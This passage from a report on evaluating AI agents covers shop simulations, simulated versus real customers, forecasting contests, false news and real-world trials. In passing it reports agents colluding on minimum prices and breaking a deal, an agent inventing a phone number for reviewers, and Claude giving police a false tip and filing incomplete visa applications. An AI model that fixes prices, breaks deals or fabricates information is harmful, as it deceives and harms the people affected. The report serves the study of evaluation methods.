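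The simulation has since become more like the shop. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* lists dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers who demand refunds among the additions. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000 in the simulated year. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 had the highest average balance, $11,182, in a version with competing machines. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because competition lowers each machine's income.

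*Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the project grew from a vending machine into AI-run stores and cafés within a year. In its third phase, an agent built on Claude manages a shop in San Francisco with a three-year lease and human employees. *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* (Schäfer) reports that the shop was losing money in September 2026, although its staff were content. The losses are weak evidence about the agent, since many new shops lose money and nobody ran a similar one under a human manager.

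A dismissal in August is more informative about adaptation. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that the agent recommended dismissing an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but had forgotten the lateness policy it wrote. People reviewed the decision and carried it out. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) adds that such agents have difficulty acting without a direct prompt. Both the forgetting and the difficulty acting unprompted also appear in replays.

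### Simulated people and real ones

Customer-service tests often use a language model to play the customer. Two studies that used τ-bench replaced that model with people. In τ-bench, an agent changes airline bookings or shop orders while following company rules, and software then checks the records.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people with 31 simulated users as customers in 165 tasks. The agent, built on GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with people. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers were easier to serve than people, and with the easiest the agent succeeded 77.8% of the time. The simulated customers tended to give all the details at once and stay polite when the agent made a mistake. When GPT-4o played the customer, 49.0% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% of people's,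 and 1.0% were short, compared with 29.0% of people's.

The software's verdict often differed from the customer's. Customers thought the agent had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations that the software marked as failures, and they rated 33% of those it passed as unsuccessful or only partly successful. Either verdict can be wrong, since a customer may not notice a wrong entry in the records, and the software may reject a solution that its designers didn't think of.

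*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) found that simulation underestimated an agent's success with people on some tasks and overestimated it on others. The agent, built on the older GPT-4o, succeeded between 67.0% and 75.9% of the time, depending on which model played the customer. The researchers then chose 18 tasks, three at each of six levels of difficulty, based on the agent's success with a simulated customer. On the hardest tasks, the agent never succeeded with the simulated customer but succeeded 30.8% of the time with people in the United States. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time in simulation, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people.

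Some of the improvement on the hardest tasks is probably due to chance. Each task had only five simulated runs, so a task with no successes may have been unlucky and would look easier in any new trial. This kind of luck can't easily explain the drop from 60% to 39%, although that drop is based on only three tasks. Across all six levels, the simulated average was 50% by design and the average with US participants was 45.2%, so the overall figure was roughly right, but the results for individual levels were off by about 15 points on average.

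The simulation's error was also larger for speakers of African American Vernacular English than for speakers of Standard American English. The agent succeeded 39.4% of the time with the first group and 50.6% with the second. An average over simulated customers would hide these differences.

The problem affects tests with invented colleagues or users, such as ORGWorld and part of EvoArena, so their scores could be too high or too low. News replays avoid it because they contain no simulated people. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly in simulation, repeating a smaller set of easy and hard tasks with real people, and reporting whether the agents' ranking changes.

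### Live forecasting contests

Forecasting contests on events that haven't happened yet give the best check on replay scores, because no outcome can leak. Metaculus compares a team of the ten best bots with a team of ten professional forecasters, and a negative score means that the professionals won. The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 in spring 2026. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a score of −0.26 for summer 2026, a difference far too small to distinguish from chance. Individual professionals still took the top four places, and six of the top ten.

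GPT 5.5's accuracy of about 25% in FutureSim doesn't contradict this. Metaculus compares bots with people on the same questions, but FutureSim gives no human score for comparison, so professionals might have got 25% too.

The questions also differ. In the spring contest, 63 of the 99 questions that both teams answered were yes-or-no, so a random guess would be right about half the time. A FutureSim agent has to think of the answer itself, and the researchers removed questions that old news could settle. On many Metaculus questions, a forecaster does well by expecting little to change, and the prompt for Metaculus' own bots recommends this.

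Finally, the forecasters differ. FutureSim's figure is for one model in one harness, while the Metaculus team combines ten bots, many with elaborate search systems. The summer entrants could also use newer models. Combining forecasts helps, as it did in spring, when the best single bot scored −4.51 and teams of two to ten bots scored about −2.

Matching the professionals on Metaculus is also weak evidence that a bot adapts to new information. The comparison uses "spot" scores, which grade the forecast that stands at one moment, so a bot can match the professionals without ever revising a forecast.

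Other contests also put bots close to the best people. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that in August bots held five of the top ten places, including first, in the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and bots. (De Neufville works with a company that enters bots.) In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* announced that several systems had probably matched superforecasters. But the human forecasts date from 2024, and the institute has to extrapolate from them. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, a reply from the superforecasters' own company, objects that those people worked mostly alone and hardly updated their forecasts. If so, the comparison leaves out updating, the part of forecasting that matters most for this report.

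Market prices are a more demanding standard. *The copier line* reports that 442 of 527 entrants on ForecastBench did worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. Forecast-Dojo's agents also trailed the market, so replay and live results agree on this point.

To find out whether replays rank agents correctly, researchers need to enter the same agents in a replay and a live contest. The most direct evidence so far is a small comparison by Chai and colleagues between their filtered web and a live contest. The results matched closely, which is encouraging, but they show which agents forecast best, not which are best at revising their forecasts.

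### What a replay leaves out

The company's monitoring agent would face several situations that don't arise in a replay. Its warnings might lead the company to close a factory or lobby a minister, which would break the no-effect condition. A replay also can't test whether the agent would recognise the consequences of its own advice when they appeared in the news.

A deployed agent would also have different sources. FutureSim's archive has no social media posts, and no replay of public news contains the phone calls and internal reports that a company receives. A replay score could underestimate how well the agent would do in deployment, because these sources would give it information earlier, or overestimate it, because they are less reliable and nobody has sorted them by date.

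Real deployment also puts more pressure on an agent to act and to please people than FutureSim does. A FutureSim agent that is unsure can leave a question blank and score 0, but an agent running a shop has a customer waiting. In Project Vend, the two agents were ready to agree a fixed price for a large quantity of onions in January, until an employee told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training models to be helpful, which led them to make decisions like "a friend who just wants to be nice".

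### When the news is false

A replayed archive contains honest mistakes, but nobody wrote its articles to deceive the agent. If most of the reports are true, an agent that believes everything it reads will appear to adapt well.

Suppose an agent gives "yes" a 50% chance on a yes-or-no question, then receives a report that points to "yes". If such reports are right 95% of the time, moving to 100% gives an average squared error of 0.05, while ignoring the report gives 0.25. If they are right only 70% of the time, moving to 100% gives an error of 0.30, which is worse than ignoring the report. The best response in that case is to move to 70%, for an error of 0.21. Moving to 100% is better than ignoring the report only if such reports are right more than 75% of the time.

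An agent that learned to react strongly to trustworthy news could therefore do badly where people plant false stories. Updating more can hurt an agent even when the news is genuine, as it did for ReLiveGym's scheduled agents.

FutureSim, Forecast-Dojo and ReLiveGym replay what was published and don't add false reports. Vending-Bench 2 comes closer to testing whether agents can detect lies, because it includes dishonest suppliers, but its score is a bank balance, which also depends on every other business skill. The false vote in Project Vend is better evidence that agents can be deceived, though it is a single incident with models from 2025.

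Researchers could test this directly in a replay by adding a false article to the archive in some runs and a true one of similar importance in others, then comparing how far the agent moves its forecast. A good agent should move its forecast further for the true article, and should undo any change it made for the false one when a correction appears. However, the false article would be easier to detect than a real hoax, because the rest of the archive would contain no reaction to it. Using real rumours that newspapers later retracted would avoid this problem, because the archive already contains the reactions and corrections, but researchers would have to find enough of these rumours.

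### Small trials in the real world

Some researchers favor testing agents on a few real tasks and studying closely what happens. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that benchmark tasks have to be precise enough for software to grade, so developers can train for exactly that kind of task. Benchmarks can also make agents look worse than they are, for example when a CAPTCHA blocks an agent that could have done the job.

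In their first trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and took it through Apple's approval process. Its two errors were forgetting where it had stored the right login details, which a person had to fix, and inventing a phone number for Apple's reviewers. The trial cost about $1,000, but building and submitting the app accounted for only $25. Most of the rest went on checking whether Apple had responded, a cost that SentinelBench measures in controlled conditions.

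Each trial has a sample of one, and nobody can repeat it exactly or compare two agents on it. Kapoor and colleagues accept this limitation. They want early warning of what agents can do under good conditions, and a single success is informative for that purpose. It is very weak evidence of reliability, because an agent with a 5% chance of success could still succeed on its only attempt. Human help makes the result harder still to interpret, so Kapoor and colleagues ask evaluators to state in advance what help they allow and to publish the logs.

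Real trials can also harm people who never agreed to take part. During evaluations and internal use, Anthropic's Claude gave Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide and submitted incomplete visa applications on a government website, according to AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026), which cites *The Verge*. Anthropic responded by cutting its internal evaluations off from the live internet.

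Trials and simulations are most useful together. A trial can reveal a failure that nobody thought to test, such as an agent accepting a false claim about a vote. Researchers can then build that failure into a simulation and repeat it hundreds of times, as Andon Labs did with some of the shop's problems. If an agent passes the new simulation, researchers should use the next trial to check whether the improvement is real.

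### Claims a score can support

| Claim about an agent with a good replay score | Does the score support it? | What else the claim needs |
|---|---|---|
| It forecast these events better than another agent did | Yes, if the gap is larger than chance would produce | Several runs of each agent |
| It will also forecast next year's events better | Partly | A second test period with unrelated events |
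| It responds well to news | Not by itself | Runs with a frozen archive and with forecasts made from scratch |
| It forecasts as well as professionals | No | Professionals answering the same questions |
| It will work well with customers or colleagues | No | A trial with real people |
| It can tell true reports from false ones | No | Planted or retracted reports |

Claims about safety need particular care because a replay score is an average. An agent that is right about a thousand small matters and disastrously wrong about one can still have an excellent score. To be 95% confident that serious failures happen in fewer than 1% of runs, an evaluator needs about 300 independent runs with no serious failure. Most of the tests described so far have three to six runs per agent. Even 300 runs without a serious failure would cover only the kinds of situation in the test.

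A better score doesn't make an agent safer. Vending-Bench measures the ability to acquire money, and Backlund and Petersson point out that a dangerous AI system might need the same ability. The score can also reward bad conduct. In the version with competing machines, the agents discussed minimum prices by email, and GPT-5.6 Sol proposed one and soon undercut it. The final balances don't penalize price-fixing or breaking a deal, so an evaluator who cares about either has to check for it separately.

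A low score also doesn't show that an agent can't do something dangerous. In FutureSim, a better harness alone raised the open-weight models' scores above the score for abstaining. A developer who uses a low score to argue that an agent is safe therefore has to show that better tools, more memory and a larger budget wouldn't raise it.
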